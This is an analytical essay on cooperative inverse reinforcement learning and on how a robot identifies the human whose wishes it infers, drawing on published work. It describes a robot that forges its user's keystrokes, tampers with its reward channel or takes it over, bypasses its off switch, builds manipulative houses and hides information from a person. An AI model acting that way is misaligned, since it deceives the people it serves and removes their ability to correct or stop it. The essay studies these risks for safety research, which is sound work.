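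Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, trained a system on general web video. They acknowledge that it is unclear what counts as an action in such footage, where cars drive into view, people dance and leaves move on trees. The system learned a code for someone entering the room and could apply it to a different video. But since no single type of body appears throughout the footage, the codes mostly describe changes at particular places in the picture. After learning to translate a robot's commands into these codes, the system still planned movements about as well as systems trained with action labels. CIRL, however, requires attributing actions to a particular person, and a code for a change in the left half of the picture doesn't identify who, if anyone, caused it.

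Reading a human's actions is much easier than it was in 2017, provided someone has already specified who the human is and roughly where the human ends and the environment begins. Telling whether the pilot intended a movement or made it by reflex is as hard as before. A robot learning to grasp cups can copy a hand movement without knowing whether the person intended it, but a robot inferring the reward parameters θ has to take the difference into account.

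### What else the person could have done

Suppose Ana orders dinner through an app. Sixty restaurants deliver to her address, but the app shows five on the first screen, and she picks a pizzeria from those. A robot that sees the order observes her action perfectly. If it assumes she compared all sixty restaurants, it will greatly overestimate how much she likes pizza.

Steinhardt and Evans describe a related mistake. If a robot believes that a person can do something they actually can't, it may infer that they strongly prefer not to do it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied such errors systematically. Their *choice set* C contains everything that the human could have chosen. For a noisily rational human, the probability of choosing option c is

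P(c | θ, C) = exp(β · r(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′; θ))

where r(c; θ) is the reward of option c and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The options that the human turned down appear in the denominator, so a wrong list changes what the chosen option seems to show.

In their opening example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing a cheaper packet that holds more. Suppose a shopper who likes flashy packets values the flashy one at 1 and the cheaper one at 0, a bargain hunter values them the other way round, and β is 2. A robot that thinks the shopper compared both packets expects the first type to buy the flashy one 88% of the time and the second type 12% of the time. After seeing the purchase, it raises its belief that the shopper likes flashy packets from 50% to 88%. If the shopper saw only the flashy packet, both types would have bought it, and the belief should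 have stayed at 50%.

Freedman and colleagues ran simulations on four 20 × 20 grid maps with patches of lava to find out which errors matter most. A simulated human demonstrated the best route on their own list. The robot had to infer how bad lava and each extra step were, and then plan a route. The researchers drew the human's and the robot's lists at random, with 24 trials for each type of error. They left out cases where the human does something that isn't on the robot's list, because the robot can then tell that its list is wrong and switch to safe behaviour.

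The measure is regret, defined here as the reward lost compared with a robot that has the correct list. Regret can be negative because an error sometimes pushes the robot towards the truth by luck. In the table, the "best route" is the best one on either list.

| Could the human choose the best route? | Robot's list, compared with the human's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some routes missing | 0.04 |
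| Yes | Extra routes added | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some added | −0.001 |
| No | Extra routes added | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing, some added | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every type of error, so a wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did. The first two rows mirror each other because the human demonstrates the same route in both cases, so swapping the two lists turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel on average if both directions are equally likely. But a real designer may well make the same mistake every time, and then the errors needn't cancel.

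The last row contains the cases where the robot's inference goes badly wrong. The human has only bad routes available and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list includes that route and several better ones, but not the worse route that the human rejected. The human's route is the longest on the robot's list and has the most lava, so the robot infers that the human prefers long routes through lava. If the worse route had been on the list, the robot would have had some evidence that the human was trying to avoid lava.

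One trial with a regret of 24.7 accounts for about half of the 2.059 average. Without that trial, the average would be about 1.07, still well above the other rows.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list, because this makes the worst type of error less likely. That seems sensible for avoiding disasters, but it won't help in the peanut and restaurant cases, where the robot's list is already too long. They also tested a human who considers only routes that end at the goal, on a map where the best route avoids both the lava and the goal. The robot's list contained one route that this human never considered, which was enough to produce a regret of 0.666.

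In CIRL, Aᴴ can therefore correctly list what Ana is physically able to do and still mislead the robot about which options she chose between. The designer could instead model her inattention in the human policy, by giving restaurants on later screens a very low probability whatever θ is, but would then have to know what the app showed her.

### A line drawn by hand

A recent robotics project shows how designers settle these questions in practice. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, built robots that steer people towards moments when their next action will reveal their goal. They write the state of the environment as

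s = (s_w, s_h, s_r)

with one part for the world, one for the human and one for the robot. The robot may get only a noisy or partial view of s_h, but it never has to work out that there is a human part or what belongs in it.

In the cooking task, a person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 meals. The software labels every action HUMAN or ROBOT. In the physical version, an overhead camera tracked the ingredients. So that the robot would not have to recognise what the person was doing, the researchers asked people to describe their actions aloud, and software matched each description to an action on a fixed list. If someone said "pan" while putting kale in the blender, the software could not determine the correct action from the description.

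With these things in place, simulated meals took an average of 18.7 steps when nobody wasted a move. The robot and the simulated human needed only 0.7 extra steps using this planning method, compared with 7 to 11 for the other methods. This is good evidence for the method, but it doesn't test whether a robot could have found the human by itself.

The same researchers also built a hide-and-seek game in which a robot hunts for a "human" hider. The hider is a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which a researcher drives with a PlayStation controller in the physical version. The human part of the state includes the TurtleBot's position and heading, but not the researcher's body or the controller. This boundary works for hide-and-seek because the seeker only has to predict where the TurtleBot will go. In the simulated version, a program drives the hider, and the human part of the state has the same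 form.

Ghose and colleagues also supply a bank of possible human policies for each task. They assume that people act rationally, make no mistakes and keep the same goal throughout. They leave the effects of errors in perceiving human behaviour to future work.

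## What goes wrong when something else is read as the human

A robot that misperceives people can come to prefer the situation its human is trying to leave, and more data may not help. Ghose and colleagues left the problem of misperceiving people for later.

*CIRL Wireheading* (Tom Everitt, posting as tom4everitt, 2017) showed this with a two-state example. *Wireheading* usually means that a system takes control of the signal that reports its reward and sets it to the maximum. Some people had argued that CIRL robots wouldn't wirehead because they use their observations only as evidence about the reward, and so would gain nothing by making the evidence look good.

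### Stuck in the cellar

We can picture the two states as a study and a cellar. At each step, the robot can go to the study, go to the cellar, or wait and let its supervisor decide. The supervisor has two buttons, "study" and "cellar", which work only when the robot waits. The supervisor wants the robot in the study.

The robot's sensors work in the study, but in the cellar they mix up the two buttons. The robot doesn't know this, and assumes that its sensors work unless it has evidence that they don't. The example then runs as follows:

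1. The robot waits in the study. It correctly sees which button the supervisor presses, but both buttons have the same effect there, so the press says nothing about which room the supervisor prefers.
2. The robot waits in the cellar. The supervisor presses "study" to get it out, and the robot reads "cellar".
3. The best explanation the robot has is that the supervisor likes it to be in the cellar.
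4. The robot stops waiting and chooses the cellar every time. The supervisor's buttons no longer do anything.

A commenter suspected that the problem came from giving the robot a move that the supervisor lacks, since only the robot can get from the study to the cellar. Everitt replied that the robot could just as well end up in the cellar by chance. The problem arises because the robot can choose to stay there and nothing the supervisor does in the study gives any information about the cellar.

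One might still hope that the robot would notice something odd. If it knows how reliably each button works, and it keeps leaving the cellar after what looks like a request to stay, then something must be wrong with its record of the presses. The version in Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, removes this check by making the robot unsure how well the buttons work. Two explanations then fit everything it sees in the cellar:

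| | Supervisor wants the study | Supervisor wants the cellar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors in the cellar | Faulty | Working |
| Button the supervisor presses | "Study" | "Cellar" |
| Button the robot reads | "Cellar" | "Cellar" |
| How often the button works | Half the time | Half the time |
| How often the robot ends up in the study | Half the time | Half the time |

The last three rows are identical, so the data never favour either explanation. If the robot starts 95% sure of the explanation with working sensors, it is still 95% sure after a thousand presses. It stays in the cellar permanently, which is the worst possible outcome for the supervisor.

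It's debatable whether this should count as wireheading. Everitt uses the word for any state in which the observed reward differs from the true one, however the robot got there. The people who thought CIRL was immune meant that the robot would have no motive to fool itself, which is true of the robot in the cellar. But a robot's observed reward can differ from the true one without that motive.

### A script in place of the supervisor

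Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, called it "a bit annoying" that the example depended on a faulty observation. He suggested replacing the human in the second state with a simple automated system that always picks the same action. In the cellar, this would be a script that keeps pressing "cellar". The robot observes every press correctly but still draws the wrong conclusion. Armstrong thought a programmer could easily make this mistake, since the robot has no basic understanding of the difference between the human and a crude machine.

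Armstrong's version is a pure case of misattribution, which means treating behaviour that the human did not produce as evidence of what the human wants. It is also harder to detect than a sensor error. When the sensors mix up the buttons, a robot with an exact model of how the buttons work can detect the error, because the press it recorded doesn't match what happens next. But the script really does press "cellar", so what happens next matches the recorded press. The robot can have a perfect record of the actions and a perfect model of the world and still be wrong about who is pressing. Instructions planted in a language model's inputs exploit the same kind of confusion.

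Everitt defended the original version by arguing that adversarial examples make it plausible that a robot would misread a person. These are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them. He agreed that much the same model could describe a person who acts irrationally because of drugs or propaganda.

A script can quickly mislead a robot that mistakes it for the human. Suppose, for example, that there are two buttons, and the human wants either outcome 1 or outcome 2. A human who wants outcome 1 presses button 1 90% of the time, and one who wants outcome 2 presses it 10% of the time. A script always presses button 1, whatever the human wants.

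Suppose a robot is certain it is watching a human and initially gives each outcome a 50% probability. Each press of button 1 multiplies the odds of outcome 1 by nine. After 20 presses, the odds are 9²⁰ to 1, or about twelve billion billion to one.

A second robot gives a 10% probability to a script and 90% to a human, and also considers the two outcomes equally likely. It has three explanations to compare after 20 presses of button 1:

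- script: 0.1 × 1²⁰ = 0.1
- human who wants outcome 1: 0.45 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.055
- human who wants outcome 2: 0.45 × 0.1²⁰ ≈ 0

Dividing by the total gives a probability of about 65% that a script is pressing the button and 35% that a human who wants outcome 1 is pressing it. A script's presses are no evidence of which outcome the human wants, so the robot splits the 65% equally between the two outcomes. Its belief in outcome 1 is therefore 35% plus half of 65%, or about 68%.

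| Presses of button 1 | Belief in outcome 1, robot certain of a human | Belief in a script, second robot | Belief in outcome 1, second robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 21% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.9999% | 39% | 81% |
| 20 | over 99.9999% | 65% | 68% |
| 50 | over 99.9999% | 98% | 51% |

The second robot also believes at first that the human wants outcome 1, because a human who wants it would press twice in a row. Then the presses become too regular for a human. A human who slips one time in ten has only a 12% chance of getting through 20 presses without a slip, and after 50 presses the robot's belief in outcome 1 is almost back to where it was before the first press.

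How well this works depends on how erratic people are, because a careful human behaves much like a script. If a human who wants outcome 1 pressed button 1 in 99% of cases, 20 presses would raise the belief in a script only from 10% to about 21%.

It also works only because "script" was on the robot's list of explanations from the beginning. The first robot gives the script a starting probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, however many presses the robot sees. The robot also doesn't notice that its remaining explanations fit badly. Any human in its model would have a one-in-a-billion chance of making two hundred presses without a slip, but the update rescales the beliefs to add up to 1, and outcome 2 fits even worse. As with choice set misspecification, the robot picks the best explanation from a list that lacks the true one.

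The difference affects what the robot does as well as what it believes. Suppose the right outcome is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. A robot that is 68% confident could gain up to 0.32 from a reliable human answer, so it has good reason to stop and ask. The first robot is so confident because of a script that it sees practically no value in asking, and it would carry on.

### Checking one source against another

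Everitt and colleagues treat the cellar as one case of a more general problem, which they call reward corruption. They start with an ordinary MDP and add a function C that specifies how the true reward in each state s turns into the reward the robot observes:

observed reward(s) = Cₛ(true reward(s))

In most states, C changes nothing. In a corrupt state, it might turn a true reward of 0 into an observed reward of 1. For example, a household robot might learn that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. C also describes what happened with a real system that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race.

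If C could be anything, no robot can learn what it should do. The shower robot might distrust the shower and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes could be the corrupt one. Everitt and colleagues prove that any policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst policy.

Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier by assuming that only a limited number of states can be corrupt, that good states are common, and that the robot can always get from one state to another and stay where it likes. A robot that treats the observed reward purely as evidence can still miss almost all of the reward it could have had. They regard CIRL as one way of building such a robot. This result is the best answer to the claim that CIRL robots are safe because they use observations only as evidence, since a robot with no incentive to corrupt its evidence may still be unable to tell which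 evidence is corrupt.

The proposed remedy is to let the robot learn about a state while it is in a different one. In standard reinforcement learning, the robot learns how good the shower is only by standing in it, where the sensor fails. If it could also ask someone in the kitchen about the shower, it would have some evidence against the false reading.

Everitt and colleagues show that this is enough under either of two conditions. The first is that the robot can learn about every state from at least one state known to be safe, such as one in the laboratory where its designers built it. The second is that at most q states are corrupt and the robot can learn about each state from more than 2q states, so that a majority vote gives the right answer. For example, if one state is corrupt, three states are enough because at least two of them are right. In both cases, the robot's average regret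 goes to zero in the long run.

IRL meets these conditions only sometimes. A person's action in one room gives information about the places it could lead to, which is better than learning only about the room itself, but those places are usually nearby. In the example above, all the evidence about the cellar comes from the cellar. Everitt and colleagues expect better results from stories, which can describe any situation from anywhere, and from careful human evaluations that the robot receives in the lab. They think a mixture of sources is probably safest.

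The vote can fail if the corrupt states give the same false report. Everitt notes that one could replace the cellar with a cluster of such states. The theorem counts states because a sensor fault typically depends on where the robot is. But a script that has taken over Ana's keyboard types the same thing whichever room the robot is in, so every state is corrupt and all the votes go to the same wrong answer. Multiple sources protect against misattribution only if they are produced independently. Ana's voice and a note from her sister would count as two sources, but ten messages from the same keyboard count as one.

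When the robot has nothing to cross-check, Everitt and colleagues suggest *quantilising*: the robot finds many states that seem good and picks one at random, instead of seeking the one that seems best. It therefore usually avoids a rare corrupt state. On a small grid with one corrupt tile, a standard learning system observed an average reward of 0.92 per step, but its true reward was 0.009 because it sat on that tile almost all the time. The best quantilising system observed about the same reward, and its true reward was 0.77, though with large differences between runs. Quantilising helps when corrupt states are rare and good ones are common, but it does little for a robot that learns what counts as good entirely from a script.

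### A robot that takes over the channel

In the cases so far, the bad evidence arose by accident. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced system would have a reason to produce such evidence itself. They intend their conclusion to cover any agent that learns about its goal from what it observes, and they name IRL among the approaches that concern them.

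In the Hear This Idea episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an AI system as its reward. Two hypotheses fit all the system's past experience equally well. The *distal* hypothesis is that reward depends on the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis is that it depends on the number that reaches the camera. If the system holds a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera, the reward follows the paper, as the proximal hypothesis predicts. From then on, the system's best plan is to control what the camera sees.

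In an assistance game, the human's actions take the place of the number. Suppose Ana tells her robot what she wants by typing. On the distal hypothesis, the keystrokes are evidence of what Ana wants. On the proximal hypothesis, the robot's job is to satisfy whatever requests arrive through the keyboard, no matter who types them. Adapted to this case, the argument has six premises:

1. The robot is at least as good as a person at coming up with hypotheses about where information about its goal comes from.
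2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test whenever the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis.
4. Testing the two hypotheses against each other is cheap.
5. Its possible actions are varied enough that some plan would give it lasting control of the keyboard.
6. If it is much more capable than the people who would try to stop it, and winning is possible, it wins.

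These imply that the robot takes over the channel and then spends whatever resources it can get on protecting it. People need some of those resources for other things, such as growing food, and Cohen expects the robot to outcompete them.

A well-known objection to the first premise comes from the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who argues that reward is not the optimisation target. Training uses reward to shape a system's behaviour, but the resulting system need not think about reward or want it. One of the podcast's hosts compares this to breeding from the best dog in each litter, since the dogs don't have to know about the selection. Cohen replies that a system can't do some tasks well without working out what counts as success along the way. For example, a system that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another must treat the score as information about its goal. The objection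 has less force against CIRL in any case, because its designers build the robot to treat human actions as evidence about its goal.

Cohen himself designed a system that violates the second premise. It judges each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible model predicts, so it avoids doing anything very new. It would therefore avoid tampering with a keyboard for the first time, but it might also avoid some new ways of being useful.

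The third premise fails for some systems. For a program that has only seen chessboards, "I'm rewarded for winning at chess" is a much simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates chess games. But a household robot needs to understand keyboards anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity. One of the hosts suggests covering the camera a few times during training and marking those rewards as wrong. Cohen answers that the system could add an exception to the proximal hypothesis, so that reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "wrong" button. He thinks enough such exceptions might make the hypothesis too complicated to take seriously, and would like someone to find out.

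The fourth premise applies less well to assistance than to reward. When the system covers the camera, the reward it receives shows which hypothesis was right. Suppose instead that the robot types "apple pie, please" on Ana's keyboard and bakes one. A CIRL robot doesn't observe its reward, so it can't learn whether that counted. According to Cohen and colleagues, no observation can refute the idea that the message itself was what mattered, but in an assistance game no observation confirms it either, so the robot keeps the probabilities it had before the test.

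What the robot does depends on those probabilities. Suppose Ana is equally likely to want apple or cherry pie. The robot's apple pie is worth 1 to someone who wants apple, its cherry pie is worth 0.6 to someone who wants cherry, and the wrong pie is worth nothing. If the robot asks Ana and bakes what she says, it expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 on either hypothesis. If it types the request for apple itself, it expects 0.5 on the distal hypothesis and 1 on the proximal one. Forging the request is the better plan only if the robot gives the proximal hypothesis a probability above 60%.

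A robot that treats θ as a fixed fact about Ana won't forge keystrokes, because it knows that its own typing is not evidence about her. CIRL defines θ this way, which is an advantage over systems that maximise a reward signal. But the designer has to give the robot this definition, and the robot can't learn it from the keystrokes, because they fit both hypotheses. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look for design principles that remove the incentive to tamper.

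Designers can also try to undermine the remaining steps. A robot that cares only about the next hour has little time for experiments and probably can't take over the world before the hour ends. Cohen warns that it might still be able to break the clock. He also proposes sealing the system and its human operator in a room and having the system care only about what happens before the door opens. This might suit a research adviser but not a household robot, which has to work in the house.

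Cohen limits the conclusion to systems that could take over. He doubts that the argument works for weaker ones, because they would do better to behave than to misbehave visibly and be shut down. This reasoning depends on people being able to switch the system off.

### Who pressed the switch?

A robot with a goal usually has a reason to keep people away from its off switch, since it can't achieve much once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) shows how uncertainty about what the human wants can instead give the robot a reason to let people use the switch. In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, is unknown. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and give the human a chance to switch it off.

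Suppose the robot gives a 60% probability to U = 10 and 40% to U = −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, a human who knows U lets the good action go ahead and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting for a rational human who knows U, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. The robot never does worse by letting the human control the switch, and it does better as long as it is unsure whether the action is good.

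The inequality assumes that the human controls the switch. But a cat might sometimes sit on it, and might then press it half the time, regardless of U. Acting at once is worth 2 and waiting for the cat is worth half of that, so a robot that thinks only the cat will press does better to act at once. If h is the probability that the human is at the switch, waiting is worth 6h + 1 × (1 − h) = 1 + 5h, which is more than 2 if h is above 20%. The same threshold applies after a press, because a robot that started with h below 20% would expect to do some good by ignoring the press, if it could.

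That margin shrinks as the robot becomes more confident in its plan. If it is 90% sure that U = 10, acting at once is worth 8, waiting for the human is worth 9, and waiting for the cat is worth 4. Waiting is then better than acting only if the robot is more than 80% sure that the human is at the switch. A capable robot will often be confident in its plans, and then modest doubt about who is pressing the switch is enough to make the robot bypass it.

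If the robot mistakes the cat's press for the human's, it gives up an action worth 2 on average, which is a modest loss. It's worse if something has jammed the switch so that nobody can press it. The robot then sees no press, concludes that the human approves, and becomes certain that U is 10, although there is still a 40% chance that it is −10. The off-switch game takes as given the robot's belief that a well-informed human has a working switch, so the guarantee is only about as strong as the robot's grounds for that belief.

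### When the robot has the right human

Identifying the human correctly doesn't remove every problem of this sort. In 2016, researchers discussing CIRL came up with an example in which the robot knows who the human is but misreads the human's psychology. The robot builds houses, and the human either approves each one or has it torn down. If the robot builds openly, 80% of its houses are flawless, and the human can see which ones are. An approved house is worth 10 and a rejected one 0, so building openly is worth 8 per house on average.

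The robot can also build manipulatively and hide any flaws. A manipulative house that the human rejects is worth 0. If the human approves it, it is worth −100 to a human who objects to manipulation and 11 to one who enjoys it. The robot doesn't know which kind of human it has.

CIRL's solution assumes that the human plays the game optimally. Someone who objects to manipulation would then reject every manipulative house, because 0 is better than −100. The robot therefore sees little risk in trying one, since the worst that can happen is a rejection, and an approval would prove that the human enjoys manipulation. But real people can't see the hidden flaws, so they approve the house whether or not they object to manipulation. The robot becomes certain that they enjoy it and keeps building houses that may each be worth −100.

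The example is troubling because the robot's model of the world may correctly predict that people will fall for the manipulation, while its belief update still uses the optimal human policy. With a realistic policy, in which both kinds of human approve, the approval would carry no information and the robot's belief would stay at 50%. A manipulative house would then have an expected value of 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 100 = −44.5, so the robot would build openly. A better model of the human fixes this error, but it wouldn't help a robot that is watching a script instead of Ana.

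A problem also remains when the robot models the human perfectly and the human is rational, because the two may see different things. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber and colleagues prove that even an optimal assistant to a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids being switched off.

For example, suppose Ana's robot wants to shut off the water to repair a pipe. Ana knows whether she will need water this afternoon. Only the robot knows whether the storage tank is full, and it can't tell her. The repair is worth 5 if she doesn't need water, 1 if she does and the tank is full, and −3 if she does and the tank is empty. All four combinations are equally likely.

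If the robot always waits for permission, Ana stops it whenever she needs water, because the repair would then be worth −1 on average. The average result of this policy is 2.5. If the robot instead starts at once when the tank is full and waits only when the tank is empty, the average rises to (5 + 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 2.75. The optimal robot therefore bypasses the switch half the time, in Ana's interest. It would be hard for an observer to tell this robot from one that bypasses the switch for a bad reason.

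The robot can also have a reason to change what the human sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Emmons and colleagues study assistants that can hide information from the people they help. They prove that if the human picks whatever seems best at the moment, the best assistant may have to hide something to find out what the human likes. Suppose Ana can have soup or a sandwich, and a note on the stove says that today's soup is burnt. She takes the sandwich whatever her tastes are, so the robot learns nothing about them. If the robot hides the note, her choice shows which she prefers. She may get one bad lunch, but the robot can use what it learns for years. Emmons and colleagues find that this incentive disappears if the human plays optimally or can tell the assistant their preferences directly.

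## Whether behaviour can show which part of the world is the human

For all the robots discussed so far, a designer decided which keystrokes, button presses or camera images would count as the human's actions. A robot that could find the human by itself wouldn't depend on that decision. It would watch everything that happens in a house, notice that one of the moving things is a person, and learn from that person's behaviour what they want.

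A sceptic can argue that watching will never be enough:

1. Any behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it.
2. A preference for simple explanations doesn't pick out the right combination.
3. The same holds when the robot also has to work out which part of the world is the human.
4. Labelled examples of the human don't settle the matter, because "whatever people labelled" fits the labels at least as well as "the human".
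5. A nearly correct model of the human isn't good enough, because small errors in it can lead to large errors about what the human wants.

If all five premises are true, designers will always have to build in assumptions that the robot can't check by watching. But some of the premises are stronger than others.

### Five explanations for a cup of coffee

The best-known result in this area assumes that the observer has already identified the human. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, also assume that the observer knows the environment and the human's policy perfectly, so it can predict what the person would do in every situation. The observer then tries to split the policy into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and bad habits. A pair (p,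 R) fits the policy π if p(R) = π.

Suppose Ana drinks coffee every morning and every evening. Tea would be better for her in the evening, because coffee keeps her awake, but out of habit she drinks whatever is best in the morning all day. The first row of the table is the truth, and the other four rows fit her behaviour just as well. Drinks not listed in the table have a reward of 0.

| Planner | Reward function | What a robot would serve, morning and evening |
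|---|---|---|
| Finds the best morning drink and has it all day | 1 for morning coffee, 1 for evening tea | Coffee, tea |
| Has coffee whatever the reward function is | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Always takes the drink with the highest reward | 1 for coffee at either time | Coffee, coffee |
| Always takes the drink with the lowest reward | −1 for coffee at either time | Tea, tea |
| Finds the worst morning drink and has it all day | −1 for morning coffee, −1 for evening tea | Tea, coffee |

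If a robot believes the last row, it gets both drinks wrong. It can't discover the mistake by watching, because every row predicts coffee twice a day for as long as Ana lives.

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy, as in the second row. Ana's behaviour with the coffee is therefore compatible with any reward function.

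Watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments reduces the ambiguity of IRL. If the agent's rationality is unknown, new environments may not help, because the observer can explain whatever the agent does there by assuming a different planner. So Premise 1 is true even for an observer with unlimited data.

### Can simplicity choose?

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

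The shortest program that specifies a planner and reward function fitting Ana's behaviour can also produce her policy, by running the planner on the reward function. A few more lines of code can wrap that policy in a planner that ignores rewards and add a reward function that is zero everywhere. This pair is the second row of the table, and its program is only slightly longer than the shortest one. The third and fourth rows are just as easy to build. All three pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest explanation of Ana's behaviour, in any programming language that can express these steps briefly.

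The last row is the true explanation with minus signs in front of the reward function and the planner. Favouring simpler explanations may not rule out this reversed pair, because which pair is shorter can depend on the programming language. A common way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve the probability for each extra bit of program. If the two signs add 10 bits, the reversed pair is about a thousand times less likely than the true one. But adding two minus signs to the reversed pair gives back the true one, so the true pair could equally well be the longer of the two. Watching Ana never changes the odds, since both pairs predict the same behaviour.

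Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the simplest one, because human bias is intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a correct planner would have to get such details right. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and people sometimes change theirs halfway through an experiment. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe without finding one.

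A critic of the paper replied that none of this shows human behaviour has a simpler explanation. Brains are complicated, so the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour may be too, and it may well be the true pair. The critic added that the same reasoning would count against physics. An empty universe with a law that lists everything that will happen also fits all the data, yet most people trust physicists to find the real laws by preferring simple ones.

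Armstrong answered that a designer could exclude the three crude pairs with two bits of information, but that others nearly as bad would take their place. He argued that a designer who excluded all of those too would have defined the right pair by hand. Another commenter thought physics might really run on simple laws, but would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drives what they do.

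The critic seems right that the conjecture has little support, but the reversed pair doesn't depend on it. Simplicity may rule out most wrong explanations, but it isn't guaranteed to rule out the one with the wrong sign, and a robot that adopts that explanation does the opposite of what Ana wants.

### How people do it

People guess each other's wishes all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions, about what others want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, that they can't have learned from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small number of them would let a machine infer the rest.

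*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studied one thing that people take into account, that others may not notice everything. In its example, Alice prefers a courtyard bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but she gets her coffee at the restaurant because she doesn't realise that she could reach the bakery through an unlocked building.

Suppose an observer watches three of Alice's trips. The first is in a part of town where the bakery is on the street, and she goes there. On the other two, she would have to go through a building to reach the bakery, and she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows about the buildings, and that she picks the place she prefers nine times out of ten, compares these probabilities:

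- prefers the bakery: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009
- prefers the restaurant: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081

If both preferences were equally likely to begin with, this observer is now 90% sure that Alice prefers the restaurant. A second observer thinks there is a 50% chance that she didn't know about the buildings, in which case she had no choice on two of the trips. The second observer ends up 83% sure that she prefers the bakery.

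Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes with shortcuts that some travellers overlooked. A standard IRL method was confidently wrong about the traveller who preferred the hidden goal. A method that inferred the traveller's preferences and awareness together was right. The researchers showed the same routes to 100 people, whose judgements were much closer to the second method's.

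This is encouraging for designers, because one sensible assumption about people corrected the inference. But the researchers chose that assumption, and the moving dot that represented the traveller was identified from the start for both the methods and the 100 people.

### From a known human to an unknown one

Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers what a human wants but not which part of the world is the human. To extend it to that question, the sceptic has to let the robot choose a part of the world, a planner for that part and a reward function together.

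Theorem 1 extends easily to the problem of identifying the human. Ana has a policy, and so do her brother, the cat, the thermostat, and Ana and her phone together. For each of these policies and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. A robot therefore can't identify the human just by finding something whose behaviour it can explain in terms of wishes.

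The result about simplicity doesn't carry over to the choice of where to draw boundaries. It holds because all the pairs in the table produce the same policy, so the robot's predictions are the same whichever pair it chooses. Where it draws boundaries, however, affects how easily it can predict things. If Ana's footsteps approach the kitchen, her voice and hands will soon be there too, so treating them as belonging to one thing makes prediction easier. A robot that sees only whether a door is open can't distinguish a person from a draught, but a robot that sees the whole hallway has much more evidence. To extend premise 2, the sceptic would have to show that good short descriptions of a household don't single out people. Armstrong and Mindermann don't attempt this.

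Premise 3 therefore looks weak if it means a robot can't find out which things are people, but it is much stronger if it means a robot can't find out which person to serve. Ana may give more orders than her guests, but a bossy guest may give even more. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without further assumptions. Whom the robot should serve is a question about how things ought to be, so somebody has to answer it for the robot.

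### What labels refer to

A designer could answer the question by labelling each of some recordings from the house as showing Ana or not. Abram Demski's essay *Stable Pointers to Value II* explains why a system can learn the wrong thing even from good labels.

Demski's example is a system that learns to build bridges from examples. If it learns to recognise camera images of successful bridge-building and then tries to produce such images, it could play a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. The designers can add examples of this trick labelled as failures, but they can't think of every trick in advance.

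Demski groups CIRL with systems that judge plans by their current estimate of what is valuable, and so have no incentive to tamper with a reward signal. But if the estimate is about camera images, such a system still has a reason to play the video. CIRL therefore solves its part of the problem only if the robot's goals can already refer to things in the world, such as a bridge or Ana.

A better design separates the two kinds of learning. The system first learns a model of the world purely to predict what will happen, then learns from the labels which *states of the world* count as building a bridge. Playing a video now fails for the right reason, because according to the system's model there is no bridge. Whenever that model changes, for example through scientific progress, the system can relearn the concept from the old examples.

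However, labelling also happens in the world, so the system's model includes it. The concept "what people labelled as building a bridge" will always match the labels at least as well as the concept the designers had in mind. More negative examples can't rule out the labelling concept, because the designers would have to label the same example both positive and negative.

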